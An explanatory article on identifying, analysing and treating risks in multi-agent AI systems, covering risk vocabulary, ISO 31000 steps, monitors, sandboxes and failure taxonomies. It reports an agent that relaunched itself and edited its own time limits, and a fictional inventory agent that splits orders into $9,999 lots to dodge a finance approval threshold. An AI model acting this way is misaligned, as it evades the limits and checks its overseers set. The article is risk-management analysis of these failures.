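# Identifying, analysing and treating risks in governed multi-agent AI systems

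## Governed multi-agent systems and the meaning of risk

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Companies build such systems to automate work that spans several tasks or departments. For example, one agent might forecast sales, another order stock and a third book the trucks. The system is governed when common rules bind every agent, whether one organisation sets those rules or several agree on them. Risk in these systems is a separate subject because a group of agents can fail in ways that none of its members would alone.

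Much of the vocabulary comes from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation that has written two reports on the subject with government support. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) covers agents inside a single organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) extends to agents that operate across organisational boundaries.

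### Agents and the links between them

An LLM agent combines a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, with software that lets it work in a loop. The agent plans a step towards its goal, uses tools to act on its environment, observes the result, and plans again. In an LLM workflow, by contrast, a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance. Reid and colleagues divide the software into a harness, which runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold, which adds tools, memory and access to services. The harness may also contain approval checkpoints, which partly determine how much the agent does before a person checks its work. In this field, saying that an agent "plans" means that its output resembles what a person would produce when planning, without implying that it has understanding or intent.

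A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a structured call between programs, a message in plain English, or a file that one agent writes and another reads. Shared files are easy to overlook, but two agents that never exchange a message still form a multi-agent system if they edit the same calendar. The agents can also have the same design. If a firm runs ten instances of one specification, each instance has its own context and counts as an agent.

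Every link needs a shared medium, such as a network or a file system. An organisation may build agent infrastructure on top of that medium. This infrastructure consists of systems outside the agents, such as identity registries, shared logs and rollback mechanisms, that mediate, constrain or trace what the agents do.

### Why safe agents need not make a safe collection

When two agents are connected, the output of one becomes input to the other. A developer can test an agent alone a thousand times without exposing it to the inputs that other agents will send. Reid and colleagues argued in 2025 that interaction changes how often familiar failures occur and creates failures that can occur only with at least two agents.

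*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the second report, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked a second agent to use it, and the second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents treated the file as evidence that the list had once existed and had recently become corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. Language models often make false statements, but here the shared file made one look independently confirmed.

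A group can also fail when no agent has made a mistake of fact. In a fictional case from the 2025 report, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles and sends the forecast to two other agents. The inventory agent orders heavily, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Demand collapses just as the stock arrives. Each agent pursues its own task sensibly given the information it has, and testing each one separately would probably find nothing wrong.

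The claim is that a system of safe agents may be unsafe, not that it must be. Reid and colleagues note that agents that vote or average their answers may correct one another's errors. So someone has to examine the group to find out whether interactions between its agents increase or reduce risk.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes multi-agent risks as "entirely new" under one heading but acknowledges elsewhere that none of the failure modes is entirely new. Both statements can be true if the first compares a group of agents with a single agent and the second compares it with a human organisation, where rumours also spread and departments also work at cross purposes. The comparison with human organisations is imperfect, though, because agents can pass an error along faster than a manager can step in, and every copy of a flawed agent has the same flaw.

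### Three common arrangements

Multi-agent systems differ in which agents can communicate with which others, how often they exchange messages, how goals are divided, how specialised the agents are and how long they keep their memory. In their first report, Reid and colleagues identified three recurring patterns.

In the first, an orchestrator agent holds the whole task, breaks it into pieces, assigns each piece to a delegate and assembles the results. A research team might use an orchestrator to delegate literature search, summarising, prototype coding and validation. Delegates generally see only their own piece, so they can't tell if the orchestrator has divided the task badly.

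A collaborative swarm has no central coordinator. Its agents share one goal and exchange messages often and in all directions, each contributing a different speciality or point of view. A company could use a swarm to diagnose a major operational fault with several possible causes. Exchanging so many messages lets the agents combine their findings, but they can also persuade one another of a wrong answer.

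The task force (in full, a "distributed autonomous task force") is the type of system most like an ordinary company. Each agent has its own standing job, and the agents exchange fewer but more important messages. When a new employee joins, a human-resources agent has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. These agents may not know in advance which other agents exist. Their goals suit their departments but may not suit the firm, particularly when the agents share a budget or staff.

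### What "governed" means

A governed environment is one where common rules bind every interacting agent. In the 2025 report, the term covered only a single organisation that controlled how all the agents were configured and deployed. Reid and colleagues assumed that the agents use common infrastructure designed for their interaction, that shared rules on matters such as access and resources apply to them, and that every participant has authenticated itself. These conditions do not guarantee that the rules are good, that a person is watching, or that the agents' goals agree, since a firm with complete authority can still give two of its agents conflicting targets.

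The second report sorts deployments into three tiers by the *minimum* common governance that binds any two interacting agents, so one ungoverned link is enough to change the tier.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them. An internal help desk is a typical case. The tier stays the same if the organisation rents the model from an outside vendor, because Reid and colleagues count the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

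In federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework. One layer is an agreement about obligations, liability and disputes, and the other is shared infrastructure, such as message formats and identity systems. Each organisation governs its own agents and has no direct control over the others'. Walmart comes close to this arrangement by using agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. The suppliers still use human negotiators, but having agents on both sides under a standing agreement would be a small change from existing practice. "Organisation" can also mean a division or a team, so a task force whose agents belong to rival business units of the same company may resemble a federation.

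Open environments have no central authority. Agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the public web, and no register lists the counterparties they may meet. An organisation that deploys an agent there can limit its agent's powers and assume that any counterparty may be hostile, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal only with agents that verifiably follow them.

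These distinctions can be hard to apply in customer service. Suppose a retailer owns both a router agent and the refund agent it passes queries to, and its customers are people. The system appears to be a plain case of singular governance. Then a customer's personal agent opens the chat. Without any change by the retailer, the system now includes an agent whose model, goals and permissions the retailer did not choose and cannot see.

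Reid and colleagues place trusted customers who have agreed to the terms of use under federated governance, with the business setting the terms. The open tier includes customers who have not authenticated themselves and authenticated customers whom the business cannot rely on to keep the terms, so a login is not sufficient for federated governance. The terms have to bind the visiting agent in practice, which presumably means that the retailer can tell whom the agent acts for and can withdraw its access when it breaks the rules. A customer's agreement to the terms years before owning an agent does very little to meet these conditions.

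The case is also hard to reconcile with another part of the framework, under which an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. Here the customer seems to have made the decision. The rule still holds if the relevant decision was to open a public channel, which is probably the better reading. But that would mean the service was exposed to the open tier from its first day, before any outside agent had connected. The retailer also cannot easily find out when one does. It could offer agents a separate entrance, but an undeclared agent can still use the one for humans, and capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles meant to keep them out. It is therefore safer to classify a system by who could connect to it than by who has connected so far.

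### How common such systems are

Designed coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026, at least among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted, which included online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups that supply agents. The firms had plenty of agents but had not deliberately connected them across business functions. Coding was the exception, because commercial coding tools start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Some customer-facing systems linked a router to a specialist, though often only one agent was active at a time, and that agent received the full context. The sample was small and hand-picked (Reid and colleagues thank ten people for it in the acknowledgements), so it can suggest a pattern but is too limited to support percentages.

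Surveys disagree widely about how many companies use multi-agent systems. Deloitte, a consultancy, surveyed 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that only 15% had scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployments, while 43% were expanding their use of agents and 42% were still testing small numbers. Yet in April, *Enterprise AI* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, reported that 73% of the companies in Cognizant's own survey already ran multi-agent systems. Growth cannot explain the gap, because the higher figure is the earlier one. The difference in wording might explain it, since far more companies can truthfully claim to run a few connected agents than to have orchestrated them at scale.

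Other industry figures give only limited evidence of how common multi-agent systems are. Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026* reports that multi-agent workflows on the platform of the software company Databricks grew by 327%, but without a starting level, this growth rate doesn't show how widespread they are. The agent that Databricks customers used most was a supervisor directing other agents, which suggests that this arrangement is popular. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* cites a survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers in which the average large firm had 12 agents, with 20 projected by 2027, but this figure doesn't show how many of those agents are linked.

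The most careful study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 67 who answered the question about users, only about 8% had built a system mainly for other software or agents. Of the deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. The researchers warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of prevalence, and their data are older, ending in November 2025.

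Orchestrated systems at scale seem to be a growing minority, but these figures don't count accidental links between agents. A firm with a dozen agents working on the same documents and calendars has a multi-agent system by definition, whether or not anyone meant to build one.

### The misread forecast

In their first report, Reid and colleagues use a fictional manufacturer to show how an ordinary error becomes a system failure. The firm runs its supply chain with four agents: one forecasts demand, one buys raw materials, one plans production and one arranges shipping and storage. Each has a standing job, as in a task force, but information flows mostly in one direction, from forecasting to shipping.

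The forecasting agent is good at difficult tasks, such as detecting seasonal trends and subtle patterns in demand, but it misreads "10.5K units" as "105K units" for a key product line in a bar chart from a fourth-quarter sales report.

The procurement agent calculates the materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices. The production agent then receives the forecast and confirmation that the materials are on their way. These look like two pieces of evidence, but both come from the same misread chart. The production agent rearranges the factory schedule, moves workers off other product lines and books overtime. The logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and extra warehouse space across three states. By the time managers notice the activity, the firm has committed millions to materials it does not need, disrupted profitable lines and signed shipping contracts that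 it cannot fulfil.

Suppose further that the firm makes 1,000 forecasts a year. That number is invented as well.

### From failure mode to risk

A *failure mode* is a specific way the system can fail. In the supply chain, one failure mode is that a wrong forecast passes from agent to agent and each one acts on it. The misreading alone is a single agent's error, and it would have gone no further if the procurement agent had questioned the forecast.

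A *risk factor* is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely without being a failure itself. One risk factor in this firm is that no agent checks the finished plan against the overall task of making roughly what customers will buy. The firm could operate like that for years without trouble. A risk factor can contribute to several failure modes, each of which can have other risk factors as well.

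The *consequence* is the harm that follows if nothing contains the failure, in this case the surplus materials, the disrupted production and the useless contracts. *Likelihood* is how probable an event is over a stated unit, such as one forecast or one year. A *risk* is a failure mode together with its likelihood and consequences. Two manufacturers with the same failure mode can face different risks if only one has suppliers who accept cancellations within a day.

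Likelihood needs care because it can refer to different events. Reid and colleagues used it for the failure in 2025 and for the harm in 2026. These likelihoods differ when somebody catches failures before they cause harm. How often the forecasting agent misreads a chart is a different measure again, and treating it as the chance of losing millions overstates the danger if later steps ever stop an error.

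The second report also draws the line between risk factor and failure mode differently from the first. The first listed conformity bias, the tendency of agents to fall in with one another's answers, as a failure mode. The second treats it as a risk factor and names the resulting event, agreement on a wrong conclusion, as the failure. The later usage is more practical because risk management, from finding failures to analysing, judging and treating them, needs events that a firm can count, and a tendency is present all the time. The manufacturer would need to find out how many of its 1,000 forecasts a year go wrong, and how many of those errors reach the suppliers.

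## Where identifying a risk ends and treating it begins

Once the manufacturer knows how many of its 1,000 yearly forecasts go wrong, it has to decide whether to accept that number and, if not, what to change. Risk managers often divide this work according to ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guidelines for any kind of risk in any industry. The current edition (ISO, 2018) distinguishes identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment.

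### The four steps

Risk identification means finding and describing anything that might help or hinder an organisation in reaching its objectives. ISO asks organisations to include risks whose sources they do not control. The manufacturer's list of risks should therefore include a customer's badly labelled chart as well as its own agent's misreading of a well-labelled one.

Risk analysis means working out what each risk is like and, where appropriate, how large it is. Analysts look at likelihood and consequences, how the parts of the system connect, how well existing controls work and how confident they can be in the result. They may express the result as a number or in words.

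In risk evaluation, the organisation compares the results of the analysis with its risk criteria, which state how much and what kind of risk it will take. It may then decide to do nothing more, keep its existing controls, consider treatments or analyse the risk further. ISO also allows it to reconsider the objective. For instance, the manufacturer might decide that it never needed procurement to run without a human buyer.

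Risk treatment means choosing measures and putting them in place. An organisation can stop the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the failure less likely or less severe, share the loss through insurance or a contract, or knowingly keep the risk. Taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity also counts as treatment, because ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad.

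ISO calls identification, analysis and evaluation together "risk assessment" and makes treatment a separate step. Reid and colleagues pose a question for each of the three parts of assessment, and ISO's description of treatment implies a fourth question.

| Step | Question | Product | In the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could happen? | A list of failure modes | A misread forecast spreads from one agent to the other three |
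| Analysis | What can we measure about impact and likelihood? | Estimates, with their uncertainty | How many of the 1,000 forecasts go wrong, and what a surplus order costs |
| Evaluation | Is this risk acceptable, or does it need treatment? | A decision and the reasons for it | Managers compare the likely losses with the limit they have set |
| Treatment | What will change the risk, and can we accept what remains? | Measures in place and a record of the residual risk | The firm adds a check between forecasting and procurement |

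These definitions may change soon. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in October 2023, but now lists a committee draft that will replace it. According to ISO (2026), the ballot on that draft opened on 7 January 2026 and comments closed on 1 March. The 2018 definitions apply until ISO publishes the new edition.

### Two meanings of "evaluation"

Reid and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that AI researchers and risk managers use the word "evaluation" differently. AI researchers usually mean measuring what a model can do, often against a benchmark in mathematics or coding, which risk managers would call part of analysis. To risk managers, evaluation means judging whether a risk is acceptable.

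Suppose engineers tell the manufacturer's directors that "the evaluation is complete", meaning that they have measured how often the forecasting agent misreads a chart. The directors may think somebody has also weighed this error rate against the cost of surplus materials and found it tolerable, when nobody has.

In risk management, "evaluation" does not include the decision to act. A manager can find a risk unacceptable without yet knowing what to do about it. *Risk Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, reproduces ISO's 2009 definition with a note that evaluation "assists in the decision about risk treatment".

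In 2026, Reid and colleagues used "evaluation" in a third sense, to mean establishing whether a system and its agents are fit for purpose, both at deployment and afterwards. This sense falls somewhere between the other two because fitness for purpose involves both a measurement and a standard to compare it with. It is safer to call the measurement "testing" and reserve "evaluation" for the judgement.

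### The scope of the 2025 report

Reid and colleagues limited their first report to identifying and analysing risks, and left evaluating and treating them to the organisation that deploys the agents. They reasoned that the later steps require a detailed understanding of a particular deployment, and they wanted to give practical advice that many organisations could use.

In the paper's table of the ISO steps, analysis covers both impact and likelihood. The paper describes its own task as identifying failure modes and analysing how likely they are. It therefore covers only half of analysis as the table defines it, leaving out impact because that depends on the deployment, the use case and the organisation's appetite for risk.

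The reasons given don't separate impact from likelihood very well. Likelihood also depends on the deployment, since the forecasting agent will presumably misread more charts at a firm whose sales reports are full of abbreviated figures. Appetite for risk affects whether a loss is acceptable but not its size, so the surplus materials cost the manufacturer the same amount however much risk its directors are willing to take.

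A division of labour probably explains the omission better. Outside authors can explain how to measure an error rate without knowing the firm, but they can't estimate what idle production lines would cost it. They can still suggest what to ask about impact, and later in the same report Reid and colleagues recommend asking how far the harm could spread, how quickly it would escalate, whether anyone could reverse it and whether it could set off other failures. As a general treatment, they also recommend controlling what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect its reasoning.

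Their method of analysis also includes evaluation. They advise organisations to test in stages, from controlled scenarios through simulations to a pilot, and to move on only when there is sufficient evidence of reliability and safety. Deciding how much evidence is sufficient requires a view of what risk is acceptable at the next stage.

In their second report, Reid and colleagues also described possible controls for each failure mode but still declined to prescribe any. The deployer chooses among the controls and decides whether they reduce the risk enough to deploy the system. The two reports separate general knowledge from particular decisions more consistently than they separate identifying risks from treating them. There is general knowledge about all four steps, including which controls have worked elsewhere, but only the manufacturer can decide what to do about its own forecasts.

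### The argument for separation

People who want to separate the study of failures from decisions about them can argue that how a system fails is a matter of fact, while how much failure is acceptable depends on values and context. On this view, if people settle both questions together, their wish to deploy the system will bias their findings, so analysts should establish the facts before anyone decides what to accept or change.

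**How a system fails is a matter of fact, but somebody has to choose which failures to look for.** Whether the forecasting agent reads "10.5K" as 105,000 does not depend on what anyone hopes. But ISO defines identification in terms of an organisation's objectives, so somebody has to state those objectives before anyone can list what threatens them. If the manufacturer counts only wrong purchase orders as failures, it will not record the workers who gave up their weekends for needless overtime. The firm also has to say how large a forecasting error counts as a failure, because almost every forecast is slightly wrong.

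Researchers also choose which risks to prioritise. In 2025, Reid and colleagues concentrated on unreliable agents and gave less attention to deceptive ones, because they judged that most risks to organisations at that time came from insufficient capability. This was reasonable, but a firm that copied their list of failure modes would also adopt their 2025 priorities.

The premise holds in a narrower form, which is that the answer is a matter of fact once someone has chosen the question. An analysis should therefore state who chose its questions and what those questions leave out.

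Which risks are acceptable depends on values and context. ISO says risk criteria should reflect an organisation's values, objectives and resources, and take account of its obligations and the views of the people it affects. Reid and colleagues observe that the same failure mode can justify very different controls in two deployments.

However, the context includes what the organisation can do about the risk. The manufacturer might tolerate an occasional surplus order if the only remedy were to give up automation, but not if a simple check would prevent it. Managers who don't know the possible treatments may be unable to finish the evaluation. So the premise supports separating evaluation from analysis, but gives no reason to separate it from treatment.

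Values also enter earlier than the argument implies, because ISO advises organisations to set their criteria at the beginning of risk assessment, though they may revise them later. Setting them first helps protect the findings, because managers who have written down a limit cannot quietly adjust it to fit the results.

One argument for separating risk identification from treatment is that mixing them lets the wish to deploy a system bias the findings. This is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence. ISO accepts that biases, assumptions and exclusions can influence an analysis, and asks analysts to document these influences and tell decision makers about them. It describes assessment as collaborative work and does not ask for a separate team at this point.

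There is some evidence that interests affect what people report about agents. Reid and colleagues note that public reports of failures are scarce and attribute this to companies' concern for their reputations. But a company that keeps a failure secret may still have analysed it honestly. It is plausible that interests also bias analysis, particularly where the same engineers build and test a system, but this evidence does not show that a separate team would produce more accurate findings.

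The argument also leaves out the difficulty that existing controls are part of the system analysts study. If a human buyer has to approve large orders, the number of wrong orders that reach suppliers depends on how carefully she reads them. ISO therefore includes the effectiveness of existing controls in risk analysis and warns that a control may not have its intended or assumed effect. An analyst could estimate what would happen without the buyer, but that estimate would describe a different system. Each treatment the firm adopts becomes part of what its analysts must examine next.

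### The American dispute

US regulators faced the same problem with chemicals and other health hazards. By the early 1980s, critics had challenged federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances. Congress ordered a study of how to make the underlying science more reliable and objective. According to the National Academies, the study committee had to examine, among other things, whether organisationally separating risk assessment from regulatory decisions would help.

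In the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the committee recommended no radical changes to how agencies organised the work. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, explained in his covering letter that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix. The same applies to AI agents. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that there are few data on how agents fail in real use, and moving the manufacturer's analysts to another department would not give them more failures to study.

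The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management as concepts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) quotes its reasoning that some people used "risk assessment" broadly enough to include comparing the risks of different regulatory strategies and, occasionally, analysing the economic and social effects of decisions. The committee assigned both tasks to risk management, and the agency endorsed the distinction in 1984.

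This makes the American term narrower than ISO's, which includes judging whether a risk needs treatment. Reid and colleagues used ISO's names for the steps but stopped before evaluation, so their scope is close to the American one. Two people can therefore agree that "assessment" should be independent but disagree about whether the independent team should say which risks are acceptable.

The committee tried to protect the science through procedure. D. Warner North, one of its members, recalled in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee wanted agencies to publish written assessments before making regulatory decisions, and to have outside scientists review them. A company could do something similar with little effort. The manufacturer's engineers could write down the error rate and how they measured it, and send this to a colleague outside the project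 before the meeting to decide on deployment.

The opposing view is that an assessment made without the options in mind may not help anyone choose between them. The Council itself took up this concern in *Science and Decisions* (2009), which called for assessments designed around the available options.

Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between two measures. One is a structured handoff, a message that must fit a fixed schema, with the quantity and the unit in separate fields. The other is a rule that a human buyer must approve every order above a certain value. To choose between them, the firm needs to know how many misreadings would still fit the schema, since 105,000 units is a valid entry, and how many of the wrong orders would be large enough to need the buyer's approval. The forecasting agent's overall error rate doesn't provide either figure, but analysts who hear about both options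 beforehand can collect both in the same set of tests.

Analysts who design an analysis around the treatment options may ignore failures that none of the options addresses. ISO partly guards against this by asking organisations to record risks they cannot treat and keep them under review. A sensible compromise is to *identify* failures without regard to the available treatments, then *analyse* them with those treatments in mind.

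### Separate questions in a loop

Another reply to the dispute is that the steps are distinct questions which an organisation asks repeatedly. ISO acknowledges that people often present the process as a sequence, although it is iterative in practice. Before the 2018 revision, the standard's introduction described organisations as identifying a risk, analysing it and *then* evaluating it. ISO replaced that passage with a statement that managing risk is iterative.

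Risk treatment, as ISO describes it, includes some assessment. After putting a measure in place, the organisation checks whether it works, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and tries something else if it isn't. A treatment can also introduce new risks, which the organisation then has to identify.

On this view, one person or one piece of software can help answer several of the questions. An engineer may find a failure and also fix it, provided the record separates what she found from what she decided to do. A reviewer can then ask whether the finding supports the decision. This keeps much of the benefit of separate roles without requiring a second department.

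The pressure to deploy remains, however. A team that can repeat the process freely may keep testing until it gets a convenient result. A written record helps only if it includes the attempts that went badly, and even then a manager under pressure may prefer to read only about the last attempt. Where a failure would be very serious, these problems are a good reason to bring in an independent analyst.

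### A runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is software that watches agents while they work. Suppose the manufacturer's monitor compares each new forecast with the previous year's sales. The same comparison code may be used for analysis, treatment or assurance. If the monitor only logs large differences, it supplies data for analysis. If it also holds back the forecast until a person has checked it, it is a control. When the firm feeds in deliberately wrong forecasts to see whether the monitor reacts, it is carrying out what Reid and colleagues call assurance, which means checking that controls work as intended.

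A monitor that holds back forecasts also affects the figures that analysts use. Few wrong orders will reach the suppliers, so a manager who looks only at the losses might conclude that the forecasting agent has become reliable and remove the monitor. The firm should therefore count the errors that the monitor caught as well as those that caused harm.

Setting the alarm's threshold also involves evaluating risk. An engineer who lets forecasts of up to twice last year's sales pass without review has decided how much error the firm will tolerate. ISO says organisations should record the outcome of a risk evaluation and validate it at an appropriate level of the organisation. But an engineer can easily set a threshold in a configuration file without going through this process, even though it may expose the firm to more risk than its directors would accept.

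### A sandbox

A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps an agent from reaching systems it could damage. During testing, it lets people observe a failure without its full consequences, which helps them identify and analyse risks. If the agent stays inside it after release, the sandbox is a control that treats risk.

Reid and colleagues discuss a case that shows how the two uses can conflict. The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues studied in 2024, is a single agent that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The researchers ran it with very little sandboxing. In one run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and a person had to intervene. In another, it saved its progress so often that the files took up nearly a terabyte. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment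 faster.

Reid and colleagues conclude that testing often reveals failures that designers would have struggled to foresee. The designers can then constrain the system, in this case by revoking its access to certain system calls or making it wait longer between saves. Here the treatment followed directly from the finding, which was possible partly because the sandbox was loose. A tighter sandbox might have blocked the relaunching from the start, and unless it logged the attempt, nobody would have learned that the agent was prone to it.

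People who report a test should therefore say whether the sandbox is part of the system they tested. If the manufacturer tests its four agents with a simulated supplier that rejects any order above a fixed size, and then connects them to real suppliers that accept everything, it has deployed a different system from the one it analysed. The test results would still show how often the agents attempt an oversized order, but would reveal little about what happens when one succeeds, such as whether the production agent treats the supplier's confirmation as further evidence for the forecast.

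### A red-team finding patched the same day

A red team is a group of people who deliberately try to make a system fail. Suppose that in the morning they show the manufacturer how an abbreviated figure in a chart can multiply an order by ten, and by evening an engineer has added a check on the units. The manufacturer has identified and treated a failure within a day, without measuring how often the error occurs or formally judging it unacceptable, although the engineer evidently thought it was.

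It is often right to fix the problem before analysing it fully. If the check is cheap and easy to remove, the firm would gain little by letting wrong orders through while it collected statistics. ISO allows the depth of an analysis to vary with its purpose and with the information and resources available, so a quick judgement can justify a small change. A patch that shut down procurement for a week would need more analysis first.

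But if the engineer patches the system quickly and overwrites the old version, the firm can no longer measure how much the check reduced the error rate. The check may also cover only the example the red team found, so a misplaced decimal point could still cause the same damage. And it may reject genuine large orders, which is a new failure mode.

The engineer should keep the old version and the chart that caused the error, then run both versions on charts that neither she nor the red team has used before. The firm could then estimate how often the error occurred on such charts before the patch and how often it still does. Someone with authority over the purchasing budget can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The firm can do all this after applying the patch, so it doesn't have to leave a known fault unfixed while it finishes the analysis.

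## Finding out how agents can fail together

The manufacturer's red team found one way to multiply an order by ten, and an engineer added a check on the units. That check doesn't address failures that nobody has looked for yet. To look for them, the firm can start with a published list of failure modes and then study its own agents. Reid and colleagues listed six failure modes in 2025 for agents that a single organisation governs.

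### Six ways for a group to fail

In a *cascading reliability failure*, one agent makes an error and the others build on it. Reid and colleagues trace the initial error to the uneven abilities of language models. An agent may summarise market trends well but read graphs unreliably. A small change in wording can alter its output, it can lose track of instructions as a conversation gets longer, and random sampling may lead it to answer the same question differently twice. People often query an odd figure from a colleague, whereas an LLM agent typically treats it as a valid starting point. The order of materials for 105,000 units is a failure of this type.

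An *inter-agent communication failure* can happen even when every statement is true. For example, during a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout. Agents can also leave out something the receiver needs, and a receiving LLM agent may invent the missing detail where a person would have asked for it.

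*Monoculture collapse* occurs when agents built on the same or similar models fail at the same time. Suppose a bank checks transactions with five agents, all derived from one base model. Fraudsters find wording that this model misclassifies, so all five agents approve the fraudulent transactions, and their agreement makes the fraud look safe. Buying models from several vendors may not solve this, because vendors often use overlapping training data and similar training methods.

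*Conformity bias* also produces agreement on a wrong answer, but here the agents influence one another. In a panel of agents planning a product launch, one argues early for social media and the rest agree, so the panel drops trade shows and business partnerships from the plan. Each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the others, so the group can end up more confident than any member was at the start. Voting doesn't prevent this if the agents can see each other's votes.

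Monoculture and conformity look the same from the outside. A firm could tell them apart by questioning each agent before it sees the others' answers. If the agents already give the same wrong answer, they probably share a blind spot. If they disagree at first and converge on the wrong answer after talking, conformity is the likelier explanation.

A group has a *deficient theory of mind* when its agents fail to account for each other's knowledge, goals or next actions. The 2025 report's example is the retailer's inventory and pricing agents, which each reacted to the predicted demand for game consoles without allowing for the other's reaction. A simpler case is probably more common, in which one agent has a tool that another needs, neither asks the other about it, and the task stalls.

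*Mixed motive dynamics* arise when agents pursue goals that are each reasonable but conflict. For example, an inventory agent increases orders to keep products in stock, while a cash agent delays them to free up cash. The inventory agent responds by marking every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for anything above $10,000, so the inventory agent splits its purchases into lots of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products. Most of the other failures on the list come from agents that are bad at something, but these two are good at their jobs, so a more capable model could make the problem worse.

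### Causes and failures

In their second report, Reid and colleagues rearranged this list. They kept cascades and communication failures as failure modes and moved the other four.

| Failure mode in 2025 | Its place in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Still a failure mode |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Still a failure mode |
| Monoculture collapse | A risk factor (model monoculture) that contributes to false consensus and to cascades |
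| Conformity bias | A risk factor that contributes to false consensus and to cascades |
| Deficient theory of mind | Part of the explanation of communication failures |
| Mixed motive dynamics | A risk factor under federated governance that contributes to collusion, deceptive bargaining and mismanaged shared resources |

The new entry is false consensus, or agreement on a wrong conclusion. Reid and colleagues describe a structural pathway to it, in which agents make the same error because they share a model, and a dynamic pathway, in which agents persuade one another of the wrong conclusion.

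A control can act on a cause or on the failure it produces. Suppose the manufacturer has three agents read each sales report and vote on the forecast. Building them on different models makes them less likely to misread the chart in the same way, but one persuasive agent can still win over the others. Hiding their votes from each other prevents conformity, but three copies of one model may still all misread "10.5K". Comparing the agreed forecast with last year's sales acts on the failure, so it could catch the error whichever way the agents reached it. A firm that lists monoculture and conformity as two separate failures might add a control for each and never check whether the agreed forecasts are right.

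The new arrangement makes mixed motives easier to miss. The 2026 report introduces them only among the risks of federated governance, but the conflict over $9,999 orders took place inside a single company. A company that governs all its own agents could reasonably stop reading before that chapter. The inventory and finance teams could count as a small federation, but a reader would have to notice that their interests diverge before knowing to look there.

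Real incidents also span more than one entry. The agents with the shared file system spent four days searching for the invented contact list, and Reid and colleagues classed the episode as a cascade that turned into "shared-understanding drift". In this failure mode, which they also added in 2026, the files, terms and conventions that agents share gradually stop matching the facts. The agents came from several companies, so the episode also shows that a group can settle on a falsehood without being a monoculture.

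### Reading what the agents did

Researchers find many failure modes by reading execution traces, which record what agents wrote, which tools they used and what the tools returned. They "code" a trace by describing what went wrong in it, then group the descriptions under labels that another reader can apply.

The best-known study of this kind is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. Expert annotators derived these modes from 150 traces. The study's dataset contains more than 1,600 traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks, labelled using an LLM as a judge. A run counted as a failure if the system did not achieve what the task intended.

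To check that the labels meant the same thing to different people, three annotators coded 15 traces independently. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators who labelled at random would agree half the time, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on 94% of labels. This high agreement shows that trained readers could apply the definitions consistently, at least to a small sample. The definitions may still miss some failures, and two readers can agree on a label while both are wrong about the cause.

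Reid and colleagues' account of the study attributes about a third of the failures to agents miscoordinating. Some agents acted against their own stated reasoning, drifted off the task, failed to ask for clarification or withheld information. The other two-thirds therefore came under system design or verification, which suggests that developers can find many of a group's failures by examining how they set up the task and who checks the result. But these are shares of the labels in one collection of traces, so a company whose agents order steel shouldn't expect the same mixture.

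The list also depends on who codes the traces and when. An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, reported 18 failure modes in four categories, based on five systems and more than 150 tasks. The later list has four fewer modes because the researchers drew the boundaries between them differently, as any careful group might after reading more traces.

Other studies have found failures that fit the 14 labels poorly. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, includes an analysis of AgentVerse, a system in which a model first has to "recruit" a set number of agents by listing them in a fixed format. With one mid-sized model, formatting errors made up 57% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems and 53% on a broad test of knowledge. The system often failed before any agent had begun the task. The researchers chose this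 case because it was an outlier, so the percentages show how bad the problem can get but are weak evidence about typical systems. Someone labelling the failures could perhaps count a formatting error as a failure to follow instructions, but that label would not show that a simple check on the output could find the error.

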